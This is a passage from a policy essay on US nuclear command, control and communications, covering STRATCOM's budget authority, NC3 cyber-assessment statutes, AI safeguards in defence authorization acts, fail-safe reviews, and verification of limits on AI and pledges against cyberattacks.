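Congress asks for functions as well. In May 2026 a House subcommittee drafted part of the next defence authorization act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Its text, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, orders a briefing on combining several companies' satellite services, with NC3 aircraft among the possible users. The committee believes that "unique platform or mission constraints should not drive stovepiped communications architectures", where "stovepiped" means having separate networks for separate missions. More routes could help an order get through, but an NC3 engineer might reply that carrying nuclear orders is one of the strongest reasons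 for a separate link.

### Who holds the money

Lin's main argument about budgets is that a service that controls the money for shared equipment will tend to favour conventional needs, because most of each service's forces are non-nuclear. It can do this through many small decisions that improve performance for its own forces, without openly rejecting a nuclear requirement.

Suppose the programme for a shared satellite terminal has $20 million left, and the Air Force can either give fighter crews faster data or add a small separate processor for nuclear orders. The crews would use the faster data every day but might never need the processor. STRATCOM can object to the faster data, but blocking it wouldn't fund the processor. Lin would therefore strengthen STRATCOM's role in acquisition, preferably by letting it allocate funds for the nuclear mission instead of only opposing decisions that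 harm that mission. US Special Operations Command is a precedent, having had its own budget since the 1980s.

STRATCOM has more responsibility for NC3 than authority to spend money on it. The Congressional Research Service describes how this arrangement developed. Congress set up a council in the act for fiscal 2014 to oversee the leadership's command and communications systems. After a review in 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made STRATCOM's commander the single operational commander for NC3, and legislators wrote that they expected "clear improvements in lines of authority and decision-making". Congress created a "unified major force program" for NC3 in the act for fiscal 2024, a budget category that gathers spending from across the Pentagon, and required a yearly assessment of the NC3 budget. Congress can now see more easily what the services spend on NC3, but the category doesn't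 in itself let STRATCOM spend the money.

STRATCOM also has an NC3 Enterprise Center to help it lead the whole enterprise. A central office can notice that an Air Force radio and a Navy radio won't work together, or that both depend on the same flawed component, but it still has to persuade the services to pay for the correction. Hays wrote in January 2026 that despite the center and STRATCOM's leading role, too many responsibilities remain divided among other organizations. In the law on NC3 cyber defence, for example, Congress required one joint team to include senior officers from each military department, the Defense Information Systems Agency, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and STRATCOM.

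Congress has recently tried to strengthen the civilian role. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 reshaped an assistant secretary's post to create a central policy lead for nuclear weapons. The Senate's version would have let the holder communicate directly with the secretary of defense, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY25 NDAA Final Summary* (2024). The next year's act instructed the Pentagon to give the office authority and resources to oversee relevant acquisition programmes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. The Senate confirmed Robert Kadlec, a health and biosecurity expert, to the post in December 2025.

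This remedy differs from Lin's. An assistant secretary can question what a service buys, while a commander with a budget could buy something else. Both would probably help nuclear needs compete with conventional ones, but neither would necessarily make the system simpler. STRATCOM is itself a user that wants more functions, including AI to support decisions, and it might buy them if it had its own money. The division of responsibility that Hays criticizes has one advantage, which is that a service may refuse a function, even if it does so to avoid paying for it rather than to keep the system simple.

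Lin wants civilians in the Pentagon and Congress to make sure users face the trade-off honestly. One way to combine his proposals would be to give STRATCOM a budget it could spend only on the minimum essential functions and their security. STRATCOM could then protect those functions without the services' permission, but would still have to justify any additional functions to someone else.

### What American law requires

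The most specific provision on NC3 cybersecurity is section 499 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. The section, *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system*, requires the heads of STRATCOM and Cyber Command to assess every year whether the system could operate through a cyberattack from Russia, China or any other threat they identify. Each must state a degree of confidence that the nuclear deterrent would work against a "top tier cyber threat", so a disagreement between them should be visible. They must also recommend remedies and explain their methods. Their report goes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the oversight council to the secretary of defense, who must send it to Congress within 90 days of its submission.

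Congress also requires the deputy defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs' vice chairman to brief the armed services committees every quarter on any intrusion or anomaly in NC3, or to notify them that there was none. The briefing must cover thefts of NC3 design information from contractors' networks. These thefts have become more serious as AI makes a stolen copy of a program more useful to an attacker.

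The annual assessment is slow, however, compared with AI-assisted searches for flaws. If each assessment catches every flaw, and a new flaw appears at a random time of year, attackers who take 20 years on average to find a given flaw (the slow rate in the earlier calculation) have about a 2.5 percent chance of finding it before the next assessment. If they search ten times faster, the chance is 21 percent. Assessing the system every quarter would reduce that to 6 percent. The quarterly briefings are not a substitute for these assessments, because they cover intrusions and anomalies, not flaws that nobody has used.

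Congress evidently expected the findings to need action. According to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, it ordered the Pentagon to submit a plan by October 2021 for carrying out the first assessment's recommendations, with a schedule and resources, and to decide who would oversee the work. It later created the joint team on NC3 cyber defence. The team must base its plan on data that could reveal an intruder and on "zero trust" principles, which mean roughly that no user or machine is trusted simply for being inside the network. These requirements fit Lin's advice to behave as if an adversary were already in the system.

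The table lists the main provisions and where they stood in December 2026.

| Provision | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 492 | Four officials assess the safety, security and reliability of their nuclear systems in even-numbered years | In force |
| 10 U.S.C. 499 | Annual cyber assessment and quarterly briefings on intrusions | In force until December 31, 2032 |
| Fiscal 2022 act, section 1644 | Orders an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack warning | Enacted; the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review endorsed it |
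| Fiscal 2024 act, section 1512 | Creates the joint team and plan for NC3 cyber defence | Team ends October 31, 2028, unless the secretary extends it |
| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1638 | Declares a policy on AI and nuclear safeguards | Enacted |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1535 | Creates a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI | Enacted |
| Fiscal 2027 act | Includes a section on hardening weapon systems against cyberattack | Bill pending |

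None of these provisions requires the Pentagon to leave out a function for the sake of security, though Section 1638 comes closest. In the text archived as AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, or the loss of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

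That policy would clearly prohibit a computer from launching missiles by itself, but it could allow a program to filter warnings, rank strike options or draft the launch order, as long as people still act on the president's decision and crews can still check the order. In the same section, Congress describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. It also calls for "particular care" that AI does not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise. The section is a useful statement of principle, but it leaves nearly every design decision open. It does not define a safeguard, set a deadline, require an official to approve uses of AI or impose a penalty.

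The 2026 act has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI highlights the steering committee, a framework for assessing AI models, and security requirements for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys. These provisions apply to military AI in general. They could improve a program before STRATCOM adopts it, but they don't settle whether STRATCOM should adopt it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes a Congress that wants to speed up nuclear modernization but doesn't trust the Pentagon to carry it out. Such a Congress would naturally require more reporting, since it can do so without giving up any weapons.

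The nuclear part of the House subcommittee's draft for 2027 contained no provision on AI in nuclear command. It would require the Pentagon's plan for the nuclear enterprise every four years instead of every two, with budget estimates covering less than the present ten years. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to add robust safeguards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated December 8, includes sections on cyber hardening and on an alternative path for testing weapons. Faster testing could help or hurt NC3, depending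 on which tests a programme may skip.

### Independent reviews

Most of the required checks rely on officials who run the system. The U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* requires biennial assessments in which each official judges the systems they are responsible for. These officials know the equipment best, but because they work with it daily, they may no longer notice long-standing risks. Cyber Command provides a second opinion in the annual assessment, though still from inside the military.

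A *fail-safe review* is a periodic independent review of how nuclear systems could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered the latest in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022. Its public mandate covers the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system that integrates attack warnings. The reviewers were to look for ways to prevent cyber-related and other risks that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent use. The findings are not in the public record, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers recommended removing any function, or whether the Pentagon would have agreed.

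In her September 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams called for a new generation of these reviews in every nuclear-armed state. She writes that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test new technology, and that AI may weaken all three assumptions. She also wants reviews to look beyond the launch system, because AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations can influence what leaders believe about a threat.

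The wider scope makes sense because, if Shanahan is right that errors pass from conventional intelligence programs into nuclear advice, a reviewer who examines only the launch system will miss their source. The wider scope would also make the review much harder. Reviewers would have to follow information through many organizations, some of which may not know that their output reaches nuclear planners, and would need clearances for all of them.

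Timing is also a problem. A warhead's safety devices may stay the same for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months. If the Pentagon updated an AI tool twice a year and held a review every five years, the reviewers would examine about one version in ten. A sensible rule might keep the periodic review for the whole system and require a smaller one whenever a new model or data source could affect nuclear advice. Somebody would have to decide which changes require a review, and a manager facing a deadline would be tempted to call most of them minor.

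Reviewers also need someone who will act on their findings, since officials rarely give up functions to improve security. A review would be more effective if the Pentagon had to answer each recommendation in writing, even if the reply were classified, and say who would pay for the change. The president could also take part. Current law requires that the president be briefed on STRATCOM's annual deterrence exercise at least once every four years, which could mean only once in a term.

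### What other nuclear-armed states disclose

Much less is publicly known about other countries. In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a commitment to keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions. This commitment addresses the same issue as the American promise of a human in the loop. It doesn't show which functions British or French officials have asked for, whether anyone has refused one on security grounds, or how independent reviewers check the result. Neither Britain nor France has a public counterpart to the annual assessment in section 499.

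China's best-known statement on the matter also supports human control, with President Xi Jinping and President Biden affirming in November 2024 that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connects this position with section 1638. It is not publicly known how China sets requirements for its command system or whether it holds fail-safe reviews.

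Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for sending launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Outsiders disagree about how much of it is automatic and don't know what software it now uses. There is no public account of a Russian fail-safe review. All four governments may do careful work in secret, but secret work does little to reassure an adversary, and other countries can't learn from it.

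American openness is also limited, because the assessments and quarterly briefings go to Congress, not the public. But the statutes show what officials must examine and when, so a foreign government can ask whether its own officials do the same. Publishing a similar list of duties would not reveal flaws in any country's system.

### Limits on software and pledges about conduct

Most international proposals would either limit the software a state builds, for example by barring AI from recommending a launch, or have the state pledge not to do certain things to others, such as carry out cyberattacks on their nuclear command systems. The usual objection, that nobody can verify limits on AI, is much stronger against the first kind of proposal.

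To verify that no machine-learned program recommends launches, foreign inspectors would have to see all the relevant software, confirm that it was the software in use, and make sure nobody replaced it after they left. They can count missile silos by satellite, but a technician can install a different program in minutes. The Underhanded C Contest showed that even a short, readable program can deceive someone who has the source code.

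Inspection could also make the system less secure. If a state let a rival copy its warning software, the rival could use AI models to search it for flaws. Inspectors might safely examine a few physical features instead, such as a pair of launch keys or a device that lets data out but not in, but this would only provide evidence about one piece of equipment on one day. The specialists at the February meeting doubted that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear material, would work for AI. The options in the summary include gradual norm-building and explicit limits on AI in launch-related functions, which AI companies could support by setting their own limits.

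A government can benefit from limiting its own software without verifying a rival's. If an AI warning tool would make a false alarm more likely to end in an American launch, the United States is safer without it, whatever Russia uses. The difficulty of verification is therefore an objection to a treaty, but hardly at all to a domestic limit. It would matter more if the function given up offered a large military advantage, because each side would then fear that the other was cheating. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. States could start with safeguards that each would want even without an agreement.

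A pledge not to attack nuclear command systems requires no inspection of anyone's code. Each state looks for intruders in its own networks, which it already has good reason to do. To use invented figures, suppose a state has a 30 percent chance each year of finding a given intrusion. An intruder who needs access for five years then has an 83 percent chance of being caught. If the victim can identify the culprit half the time, the chance of being both caught and identified is about 42 percent. A pledge can therefore be partly verifiable even if most intrusions escape notice in any one year.

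Deciding what the pledge should forbid is harder. If it bans sabotage but allows spying, a state that finds foreign software in a launch centre can't tell whether the other side has broken the pledge. A ban on all intrusions would be much clearer, but governments would have to give up intelligence they value, some of which may reassure them. An adversary also can't promise to spare every satellite that carries nuclear orders unless it knows which ones do, and it might refuse if the same satellites guided conventional attacks on its troops.

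A pledge might well fail in a war. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, more than four fifths of the teams with a cyber exploit used it in the second crisis, and a pledge might not have stopped them. But those teams received their exploit ready-made. A real one takes years of intrusion and rehearsal, nearly all of it in peacetime, so a government that kept its pledge until the crisis began would probably have no working exploit.
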